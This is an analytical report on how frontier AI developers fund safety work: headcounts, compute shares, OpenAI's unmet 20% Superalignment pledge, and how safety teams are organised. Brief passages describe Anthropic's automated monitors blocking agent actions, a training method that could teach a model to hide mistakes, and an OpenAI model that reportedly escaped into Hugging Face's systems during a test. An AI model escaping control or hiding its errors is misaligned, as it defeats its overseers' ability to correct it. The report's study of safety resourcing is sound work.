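But safety teams have some strengths. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson describes a theory that attributes a unit's power to how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it is to replace and how central it is to other units' work. Safety researchers are scarce, and they deal with the serious uncertainty of whether a model is dangerous. But they are less central, since a product group can often launch without them. According to Bell, when Hickson and his colleagues tested the theory on 28 departments of breweries in western Canada, they found that no single source of power was enough and that the most powerful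 departments had all of them.

A rule requiring the safety team to approve every model release would make the team central. An accident could do the same for a while, because other units would need the team to tell them when they could safely resume work. Companies already pay for fire precautions, financial audits and plenty of other work whose successes are invisible. The law requires much of this work, so it resembles Wanat's mandatory requests, and its funding does not depend on a strong advocate.

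### A worked example

A simple model shows how much a change in priorities could move a safety budget. Suppose a firm divides 100 units of compute between product work, x, and safety work, y. It wants to make

a√x + b√y

as large as possible, where x + y = 100. Here a and b stand for how much the firm values each kind of work, and the square roots mean that every extra unit of compute adds less than the one before.

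The firm has found the best division when a little more compute would add the same value on either side. Otherwise it could gain by moving some across. An extra unit of product work adds about a/(2√x), and an extra unit of safety work adds about b/(2√y). Setting these equal gives

y/x = (b/a)²

Some invented values show what this implies.

| Situation | a | b | Units for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
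| Starting point | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Identity makes the firm value safety more | 3 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Rivalry makes product work more valuable | 4 | 1 | about 6 |
| Both changes together | 4 | 1.5 | about 12 |
| The firm counts all the benefits to society | 3 | 2 | about 31 |

Because the formula squares the ratio, fairly small changes in priorities have large effects on the budget. Valuing safety 50% more doubles its budget, while a one-third rise in the value of product work cuts it by about two-fifths. When both happen, safety gets about 12 units, only slightly more than at the start. Without the effect of identity it would have received about 6, though an outsider might conclude that identity had made no difference. In the last row, the firm would triple its starting safety budget if it counted the benefits to everyone. Even the strong identity in the second row closes less than half of the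 gap between the starting budget and that level.

The total amount of compute does not affect how the firm divides it. With only 80 units and the original values, safety would get 8, which is still 10%. This result depends on the square roots, and other formulas could give different answers. Still, if safety's share fell during a shortage, one would want to know whether product work had become more valuable or the safety team had lost an argument.

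The model leaves out safety work that makes a product more valuable, for instance by making it reliable enough for a hospital to buy. Including this work would raise the safety budget for purely commercial reasons.

The model also leaves out power, because it assumes that a single decision-maker knows the values of a and b and weighs them fairly. If the product group had enough influence to make its work count for twice what it was worth to the firm, a would in effect be 6 instead of 3, and safety would get fewer than 3 units. The final budget alone would not show whether the executives cared little about safety or the product group had argued better.

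### When the chief executive decides

Bargaining may matter less at a company where a few people hold most of the authority. A chief executive who wants more safety work can order it, and Brockman's control of all four arms of OpenAI would let him settle many disputes between them himself.

There is some evidence that central control can limit bargaining. Chaffee (1981), also reviewed by Bell, repeated the Illinois research at Stanford University with ten years of data on 38 departments. Power influenced budgets there too, but less than at Illinois. Stanford's provost, its chief academic officer, allocated money by explicit criteria and used computer models to reduce uncertainty. A study of a large state university found that departments that argued for criteria favourable to themselves tended to receive less of the general funds, which administrators allocated, but more of the funds that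 committees of department representatives allocated.

However, Bell points out that the provost and his staff had to use their own standing and persuasion to get the Stanford system accepted. They could then decide what counted as excellence. Departments had less room to bargain because the provost's office had gained power. A provost with different values could have used the same procedures to favour different departments.

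Central leaders also know less about each project than the people who run it. *Strategic Resource Allocation* examines the resulting choice between setting a project's resources centrally and letting better-informed project managers decide. A chief executive can order that safety work get 10% of the company's research compute, but will find it harder to judge which projects deserve it or whether a capability group has relabelled some of its own work as safety. If Bower was right about sponsors, the chief executive may never hear of the best safety proposals.

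Concentrating power can even produce more politics. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight firms in the microcomputer industry, which was then changing fast. They defined politics as the often covert things executives do to gain influence over decisions. They traced it to centralised power, finding that autocratic chief executives engaged in it themselves and provoked it among their subordinates. The sample is small, but of the organisations in these studies, these firms are probably the most like today's AI developers.

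A safety team under a powerful chief executive has to convince one person instead of many. The team could gain a large budget quickly, and lose it just as quickly if that person's priorities changed. If leaders do override bargaining between units, safety's share of resources should change when a leader leaves or changes their mind, and should depend much less on which units bring in revenue.

Leaders must also keep enforcing their decisions after they turn to other matters. A chief executive could in good faith promise a safety team a tenth of the company's compute, but the team would still have to compete for it every week with managers who wanted the same capacity to meet launch dates and finish training models.

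## How much of their compute and staff developers give to safety

If a chief executive promises a safety team a tenth of the company's compute, no one can tell whether the promise was kept unless someone measures what the team gets. Developers publish little information of this kind. The two measurements that come closest, both from 2026, are an outside firm's estimate of how many people work on safety at four developers and Anthropic's account of how it used its research compute during one week in July.

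### Counting safety staff

The Bloomberg writer Parmy Olson asked leading developers for figures on their staff for a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). They declined, so Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was at most about 3.4% of the four companies' estimated workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

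Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It counted work on aligning AI tools with human values, on security, and on preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. According to the column, which the Indian business newspaper Mint reprinted, the firm gave the companies the benefit of the doubt by searching among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" and by including temporary safety fellows and even bug bounty participants, who are often outsiders rewarded for reporting flaws.

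Those choices push the count up, but scraping public data also misses people who work on safety without mentioning it online. Security engineers, for example, may prefer not to advertise what they protect. Olson accepted that the count probably missed some staff at each company.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, though none offered a better number. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people reduce risks from advanced AI as their day job, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. The objection has some merit, because a count of full-time safety staff leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety. If 1,000 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on it, they would do as much safety work as 100 full-time staff. But even if Glass.ai missed half of the full-time safety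 staff, the true share would be only about 7%.

If identity directs spending, Anthropic should employ proportionally more safety staff than its rivals. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff there in March, almost a third of its total for the four developers. Their share of Anthropic's workforce would have been above the four-company average only if Anthropic had fewer than about 3,500 employees at the time. It had about 5,300 by 30 September, according to a review of its prospectus in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The 119 would be 2.2% of that later workforce, but a company can hire many people in six months, so the share in March may have been well above that.

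Headcount is also a poor guide to influence. One person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how every Claude model should behave, and that person's work may matter more for safety than a much larger team's. Olson instead cites the single main author as a sign of how little the company invests.

There is less evidence on other developers. Google DeepMind told Olson that an "extensive team" contributes to safety across the company, but gave no number. xAI did not reply, and Glass.ai did not cover Meta.

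### Anthropic's sample week

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude does, how closely the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The 6% safety share of R&D compute mentioned earlier is one of these figures, and Anthropic measured it from 13 to 20 July. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety's share of compute for AI-driven R&D was about 12% in the same week. Anthropic counted alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety work. Neither total includes compute for serving customers.

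The 12% figure covers a narrower kind of research. Infobae describes it as safety's share of the R&D compute that AI agents direct, and Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, as its share for research that AI itself carries out. If this research is part of the same R&D total, it cannot have used much more than half of the compute, or its safety work alone would exceed safety's 6% share of the total. If it used a quarter, it would account for half of all safety compute, and safety's share of the remaining, human-led research would be only 4%. One plausible reason is that people still start the largest training runs, which are capability research.

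It is easy to lose track of which total a percentage refers to. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. These figures are shares of the company's research compute, not of all its compute, and the safety work they cover is at least partly research rather than only monitoring of its models.

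It is unclear whether Anthropic's 6% figure for safety compute includes monitoring. Anthropic's examples of safety work do not mention monitoring, but the company does a lot of it. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform, and an automated monitor checked each of their actions before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reads records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which around 50 reach a human. If the 6% excludes the compute used for monitoring, it misses a substantial part of Anthropic's safety work. If it includes that compute, less than 6% was left for alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

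A week is also a short time over which to measure a research budget. Suppose a company uses 50 units of compute for research, including 3 (6%) for alignment. If a training run using 20 of the 50 units ends and the company uses those chips to serve customers for a week, alignment's share rises to 10%, although the alignment team has no more compute than before. Anthropic plans to publish its figures regularly, which would show how much they vary.

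Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. The remark covers all three sets of figures, so it may refer mainly to how much research Claude does. But if Anthropic also meant compute, it was acknowledging that competition with other developers helps determine how much compute safety work gets.

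Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published comparable figures. OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to one safety effort in 2023 and has since estimated its monitoring overhead, but neither figure measures the share it gives to safety. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic's 6% is high or low for a frontier developer, let alone whether the company's identity raised it.

### What the prospectus adds

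Anthropic filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, and Reuters later reviewed it. According to The Indian Express, the draft put the company's 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion. It described risks in about 80 of its 261 pages of main text but did not disclose how much Anthropic spent on safety research. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

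This passage describes budget competition about as plainly as a company is likely to. But companies have legal reasons to list anything in a prospectus that might later disappoint investors, so the passage shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the competition worth mentioning, but it is not evidence that safety research usually loses.

Anthropic filed the public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, its three main costs are serving paying customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls under R&D. The company calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

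But the July figure can be compared with the spending in Anthropic's public filing. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, up to $640 million to free access to Claude by Tom's Hardware's estimate, and at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, to training, research and internal use. If 6% of that last amount went to safety work, it came to about $360 million over the six months, or 4% of the total.

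The estimate is rough because it applies the result of one July week to the previous six months and assumes that "training, research and internal use" matches what Anthropic meant by AI R&D. Internal use could include work that isn't AI R&D, such as a company lawyer asking Claude to check a contract. The estimate also leaves out salaries, which may be a larger share of the cost of research that needs little compute.

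The same accounts show how safety's share of compute can change without anyone deciding to change it. Training, research and internal use took about 52% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 66% a year later. If safety work had received 6% of research compute in both periods, its share of the company's total would have risen from 3.1% to 4%, because research grew faster than serving customers. Spending on it would have grown about fivefold, from $72 million to $360 million. An executive could accurately report a constant share of research compute, a rising share of total compute or a fivefold increase in spending.

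### One budget, several percentages

Deciding what counts as safety work causes similar trouble. A hypothetical company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 to serve customers and 50 for research. The research half includes 3 units for alignment work, 2 for monitoring the company's own research agents, and 4 for training that makes models equally safer and more capable.

| What the company counts as safety work | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
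|---|---|---|
| Alignment work only | 6% | 3% |
| Alignment work and monitoring | 10% | 5% |
| Alignment work, monitoring and the mixed training | 18% | 9% |

The company could report anything from 3% to 18% without changing how it allocates its compute. A firm that wanted to look careful would be tempted to report the bottom row and omit the total. Anthropic did the opposite when it excluded evenly mixed work from its 6% figure.

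A percentage also doesn't show where extra safety compute came from. Suppose the imaginary company raises its alignment work from 3 units to 8. If it takes the 5 units from capability research, its models improve more slowly, and alignment's share of research compute becomes 16%. If it takes them from serving customers, they get less service, research grows to 55 units, and alignment's share becomes a similar 14.5%.

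*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers while AI is advancing quickly. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. Moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but moving it from capability research delays them. The delay gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for the better services that stronger models would provide. If those improvements are worth enough to customers, the developer should take the compute from their current service. Otherwise, it should take some from capability research as well.

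In Gan's baseline, shifting compute from customers to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These results depend on assumed values for how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. They suggest that a report on safety spending should include the compute used to serve customers in the total, because an outsider who sees only the research budget cannot tell whether the company took compute from customers for safety.

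Even a well-defined share of compute is a poor measure of whether a safety team has enough. A team that studies how existing models reason might need no more than 2% of the developer's total, while one that has to retrain a frontier model to test each idea might need more than 15%. It would help to know how often safety teams ask for compute and do not get it.

### Dean and Larsen's accounting scheme

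Dean and Larsen, who proposed the log of computing jobs mentioned earlier, want AI companies to publish regular accounts of their compute and have outsiders check them. Both write for the AI Futures Project, which wants developers to slow down, and the scheme is meant to let companies prove they are doing so. It would also settle many of the choices that make safety shares hard to compare.

Under the scheme, a company records every job in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and labels it as R&D, serving customers, internal use of models, or monitoring. Each entry includes details that let someone check the label, such as the owner, code and datasets for an R&D job, or a pointer to the work being watched for a monitoring job. A new chip can do far more in an hour than an old one, so the company converts all the hours into a common unit.

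AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. Chips that are switched off, broken or waiting for work count as idle. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented figures:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
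| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Non-capability R&D is about 6% of all R&D here, the same as Anthropic's safety share in July. Readers who count misuse checks as safety work can add the 4% of all compute used for safeguard classifiers, for a total of 8%. The table covers every use of compute, so readers can apply their own definition of safety work instead of the company's.

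However, Dean and Larsen's rule for mixed work is stricter than Anthropic's. If a method mainly made a model more honest but also made it slightly better at its tasks, Dean and Larsen would count it as capability research, whereas Anthropic would presumably have counted it as safety work. Two companies with identical research could therefore report different safety shares by following different rules.

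Non-capability R&D is not the same as safety work either. Westover and Sheffield's definition, which serves the same purpose, would count some narrow product development as non-capability work, so a company could enlarge that category without doing more for safety. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for slowing AI progress, but it would be a mistake in judging a safety programme, where an experiment that uses little compute might be the most useful one of the year.

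Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the accounts about every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects. The projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. This would make it risky to relabel capability research as non-capability work. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capability really belonged to capability research, the chance that all 30 picks missed it would be about 4% (0.9^30). This assumes that the descriptions are honest or that someone checks them.

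Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that an outside auditor would have to confirm both that the company used the compute on its books as claimed and that it has no other compute. Without the second check, a company could publish an accurate account of some of its data centres and run its largest training job in another.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company trying hard to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If they mean 6% of all compute, that is more than the 4% for non-capability R&D in their example. With that margin of error, auditors could detect a fall in capability research from 64% of compute to 20%, but they could easily miss a company cutting its safety research in half.

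## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute, and how requests were decided

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, head of alignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they set themselves four years to solve the problem, and the company promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Less than a year later both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had closed the team. People who knew the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%.

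### Why the team wanted so much compute

In 2023 OpenAI aligned its models mainly by asking people to choose between sample answers and training the models towards the answers they preferred. Leike expected this to stop working once models did things people could no longer judge, such as writing a huge program with a hidden flaw. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert. If tests showed it could be trusted, OpenAI would run an enormous number of copies to work on aligning its more capable successors.

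Leike described the strategy as an attempt to "turn compute into alignment", and most of the plan could use as much compute as the company was willing to give. AI assistants would help people find mistakes in other models' work, and should find more of them with more compute. Automated tools would search a whole model's internals for signs of trouble. Once the automated researcher existed, running more copies would produce more research.

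In episode 24 of a podcast on AI risk, Filan (2023) asked Leike why OpenAI had settled on 20% and not 5% or 80%. Leike replied that the number had to be large enough to show the company was serious, but that a much larger one might have made people doubt that OpenAI could keep its word and still train frontier models. The figure therefore seems to have been based on what the company could credibly promise. Leike did not know how much compute the research would need. It might need far less than 20%, or the team might have to ask for more, which he was fairly optimistic about getting. The team had about 20 people, and he doubted it would pass 100 in the four years.

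The promise also helped OpenAI keep its staff. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*). Leike told them that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". A company can get this benefit before it provides any of the compute, which is one reason to look at what the team received.

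### What the team received

For the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team. They said OpenAI had never allocated the promised compute. The team got a much smaller amount from the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute, to start new projects. Executives routinely turned down Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not comment.

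Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, short of the 20% pledged. One of the team's researchers added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. If the 1% to 2% figure counted chips rather than processing power, the team's share of processing power was even lower. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

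Nearly all of this evidence comes from the team's side, and most of the sources are anonymous. Kahn and The New Yorker's reporters may have spoken to some of the same people, so the second account may not be fully independent of the first. The sources had good reason to hide their names, because OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. OpenAI does not seem to have published its own figure for the team's compute, although doing so would be the easiest way to rebut the 1 to 2% claim.

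A more innocent explanation is that a new team of two dozen people could not yet use a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Leike said something close to this in the summer of 2023, when he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that none of the current methods was ready to run at scale. But in that case the team should have made few requests for executives to refuse. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

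Bower's finding that projects need a sponsor fits part of this history. In November 2023 Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get compute after that. Sutskever had been its only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its allocation. But another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If that is right, even Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and director, could not get the company to deliver what it had promised.

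### Resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. Leike resigned the same week. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his statement that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

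OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun merging the work into its other research teams "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI did not close the team simply because its leaders had left. OpenAI has since disbanded other groups, including a seven-person team described in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

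Altman conceded that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer reply, he and Brockman said that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They also set out a different research strategy, which Kahn describes as testing the models under development much more and relying less on theory about how to make future ones safe. Someone who believes that researchers learn about alignment mainly from existing models could refuse Superalignment's requests in good faith. But the disagreement may have been narrower, because Leike's team also experimented on current models to study problems it expected in later ones, and it hoped its methods would help align GPT-5.

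Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers, from different teams, who left in the months before the closure. Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that, according to a former researcher, nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August. These departures fit identity theory, but they did not prevent the team's closure, and the public learned only afterwards how executives had treated its requests.

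### To the team or to the problem?

On the day Fortune published Kahn's investigation, OpenAI (2024) released a safety update for a summit in Seoul. The company wrote that its safety work had "always happened across OpenAI". It listed ten practices, from testing models before release to protecting children and elections, and did not mention the 20% pledge.

In a July 2024 letter, Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to honour its pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its compute to "safety efforts across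 the entire company".

OpenAI has a good case that it did not promise the compute to one team. In its announcement, it first offered the 20% "to this effort", directly after introducing the new team, but later offered the same compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its chief bet on basic research and said it expected many teams to contribute. When Wiblin remarked that the team would have an extraordinary amount of compute per person, Leike corrected him, saying that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another group might spend much of it scaling up methods that Superalignment had invented. He said this within weeks of the announcement, even though it would have suited him to claim all the compute for his own team.

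OpenAI would have kept its promise only if other teams were using the rest of the pledged compute to work on aligning superintelligence. It is hard to see which teams those were when the Superalignment team, the company's chief bet on the problem, could not get its own requests approved.

Altman's version in 2024 also changed the subject of the pledge from superintelligence alignment to safety in general. OpenAI had separated the two in 2023, when it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation. Leike told Filan that probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, were already working on the alignment of current products. If OpenAI counted the compute used for all this existing work, it could get much closer to 20% without doing anything more about superintelligence. The senators had made this easier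 by asking about "research on AI safety". They had also left out the words "secured to date", which greatly affect how much compute was promised.

### How much 20% could mean

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate its 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Leike did explain that "secured" compute meant everything OpenAI had access to in July 2023 plus everything it had ordered. The pledge therefore did not cover the large amount of compute that OpenAI was about to buy.

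For illustration, suppose that the secured compute came to 100 units a year, that this was also OpenAI's capacity in the first year, and that capacity then tripled annually, as it roughly did from 2023 to 2025. Over four years the company would have

100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units

| Reading of the pledge (invented units) | Total over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's capacity | 800 | 20% |
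| 20 units every year | 80 | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 20 | 0.5% |

Anyone who heard that OpenAI was giving a fifth of its compute to the problem would have expected roughly the share in the first row, which is 40 times the share in the last. A fixed 20 units is a fifth of the company's capacity in the first year but less than 1% in the fourth. Outstanding orders would raise the shares in the two lower rows somewhat, doubling them to 4% and 1% if the orders had brought secured compute to 200 units a year.

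One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than in alignment. Leike thought the pledge should instead be compared with what the company had previously spent on alignment, and by that standard the increase was much more than threefold. They could both be right if OpenAI's total compute grew even faster.

Whether the reported 1 to 2% falls short of the pledge depends on the reading. In the first year it would be one or two units, well below 20 and also below 5. But a team that received two units a year for three years would have had 6 of the 20 units in the last row, and OpenAI could supply the other 14 in the fourth year with about 0.5% of that year's capacity. The four years end in July 2027, so the company still has time to meet the pledge in this smallest form.

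Leaving most of the compute until the end would have made some sense, because the plan was to use the most once the automated researcher was working. But nobody had written down a schedule, so the team could not prove in any given quarter that executives had broken the pledge, and executives could always put off the compute to a later quarter. OpenAI had announced what sounded like a ring-fenced budget, one that other units cannot claim, and then made the team compete for its compute every three months.

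### Credits and the "code red"

Competition for compute at OpenAI extended far beyond safety work by the end of 2025. Core Memory's podcast interview with chief research officer Mark Chen, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), introduces him as having to rank about 300 projects in a lab of 500 people and helping decide which get compute. According to Core Memory, employees beg him for more chips.

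The Financial Times described the results in February 2026, in the report on computing credits that The Irish Times reprinted. Ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT. In December, Altman had declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude improved at writing code. Researchers outside language models complained of refusals, but the newspaper dated these only to "recent months", so they may have begun before the code red. One person said that the company had been winding down unrelated projects for a year, and Altman's order probably strengthened a preference that executives already had.

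The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected, though both had working products. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman gives a technical reason for putting the GPT models first. He argues that a company with limited compute will find it very hard to sustain two separate lines of models. A speech interface can be a variation on the main model and benefit from each improvement to it, but in his view Sora belonged to a separate line.

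Jerry Tworek's case is known in the most detail. He was a vice-president of research who had been at OpenAI for seven years and had led its work on reasoning models. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knew. People close to him said the company's leaders rejected his appeals for compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki reportedly thought OpenAI's existing language model architecture was more promising than Tworek's approach. Tworek left in January 2026.

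Chen, who disputed the newspaper's account, said that long-term research included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. That number does not show how often those researchers got what they asked for. One former senior employee said that the company was willing in theory to support other research, but made it so difficult to direct resources to it that people felt like second-class citizens. Another person said that work outside the central teams had become "increasingly political", roughly as one would expect from the university studies.

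### Whether safety teams fared worse

Superalignment's experience was a lot like Tworek's. In both cases, a senior researcher wanted compute for a problem that would take years, research leaders refused, and the researcher resigned. Both cases also involved a scientific disagreement, so money may not have been the only reason for the refusals. Neither Tworek's record nor Sora's customers were enough to protect them. The most important factor seems to have been whether a project would improve the next version of the main language model. Superalignment worked on language models too, but much of what it hoped to learn would be useful only for later, far more capable ones.

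Some evidence suggests that safety did worse. OpenAI had publicly promised compute to Superalignment, and there is no sign that it had made Tworek a similar promise. If the team received 1 to 2% of the company's compute when it might reasonably have expected 20% in its first year, it got between a twentieth and a tenth of that share. The claim that the team was left with the oldest chips would be further evidence, but OpenAI disputes the reason for it.

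By a rough estimate, Superalignment's members had less compute each than the average researcher. The team's 25 people would have made up 5% of a lab of 500, and a larger share in early 2024, when the lab was presumably smaller than at the time of Chen's interview. More than half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2024, so the team's 1 to 2% of the total was less than 4% of research compute. But a few enormous training runs raise the average, and most exploratory teams probably fell below it too.

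This evidence can't settle the question, because the two sets of complaints come from different years, when different executives made the decisions. Settling it would require the requests from a single quarter, sorted by field, showing how much each team asked for and received. From what is known, I would not conclude that OpenAI's executives singled out safety.

 The refusals look more like the ordinary treatment of research that was far from the next model.

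Even equal treatment fits poorly with the theory that identity directs spending. A company that saw safety as central, and had just said so publicly by pledging 20% of its compute, should have put Superalignment ahead of other long-term research when compute ran short. Budget competition, especially the quarterly reviews and the loss of Sutskever, explains the outcome better.

The executives' view of the risk may also explain it. When Leike's team tried GPT-4 on alignment research in 2023, it was "just not smart enough" to be useful, and few people would have thought a model that weak was likely to escape human control. Executives who thought the danger was years away could justify delaying the research, though Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that he wanted to solve the problem before anyone needed the solution. By September 2026 the executives no longer thought the danger was years away, and OpenAI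 paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to its *People must remain in control of the future*.

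## Where safety staff sit in the company and how that affects their resources

Superalignment was a separate team that relied on research executives for its compute. A company can instead spread its safety staff among the teams that build models and products, or give a central unit the power to block releases. The choice affects how much safety staff can spend, how early they hear about problems and whether they can act on them.

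| | Separate safety team | Safety staff inside other teams | Central unit that can block releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets its budget | The executive above the team's head | The manager of each product or research team | The chief executive or the board |
| Who can take its people | Senior executives, by reorganising | The same manager, at any time | The chief executive or the board |
| What it sees early | Whatever other teams show it | Its own team's plans and designs | Little before the final tests |
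| What it can stop | Its own projects | Small design choices | A release, unless leaders overrule it |

A safety engineer who works inside a research group can catch a problem early enough to save a lot of compute. Suppose the group plans a training method that would teach a model to hide its mistakes. The engineer could object at the planning meeting, and changing the plan might take an afternoon. A separate safety team might not find the problem until it tested the trained model, when fixing it could mean repeating the run. But the engineer inside the group works for a manager with deadlines. If a launch is late, that manager can move the engineer to fixing bugs the same day, without having to tell anyone outside the group that the safety work has stopped.

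A central unit's strength depends on what it is allowed to do. In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The Information noted that its members, Altman and three other directors, made up half of the company's board. That September Altman left the committee, and OpenAI gave it the authority to delay a release.

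Even a safety unit that can veto releases acts late in a model's development. The OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face's systems escaped during a test, so a unit that only examined models before launch could not have prevented it. Such a unit also needs good evidence from the teams that run the tests. If those teams have had a week for work that needs a month, the unit may have no grounds for refusing a release.

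Authority can also belong to a person more than to a team. Aleksander Mądry led OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, until the company reassigned him in 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all".

### What people doing the work report

Companies use the term "responsible AI" for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI products. The people who do this broader work have trouble getting resources, much as safety staff do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of these workers, published between 2019 and August 2025. The team began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing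 new. Two team members annotated the papers, and the whole team helped sort the findings into themes. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies ran controlled experiments.

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Participants in many of them described severely understaffed teams. Senior managers hired for products and models first and kept software engineers and data scientists on core development, which left few people with the skills to test a model for bias or explain its decisions. Those who did the work often took on tasks well outside their jobs, and many studies cite this as a major cause of burnout. Some participants said colleagues avoided the field and chose work with better resources, which presumably makes the shortage worse.

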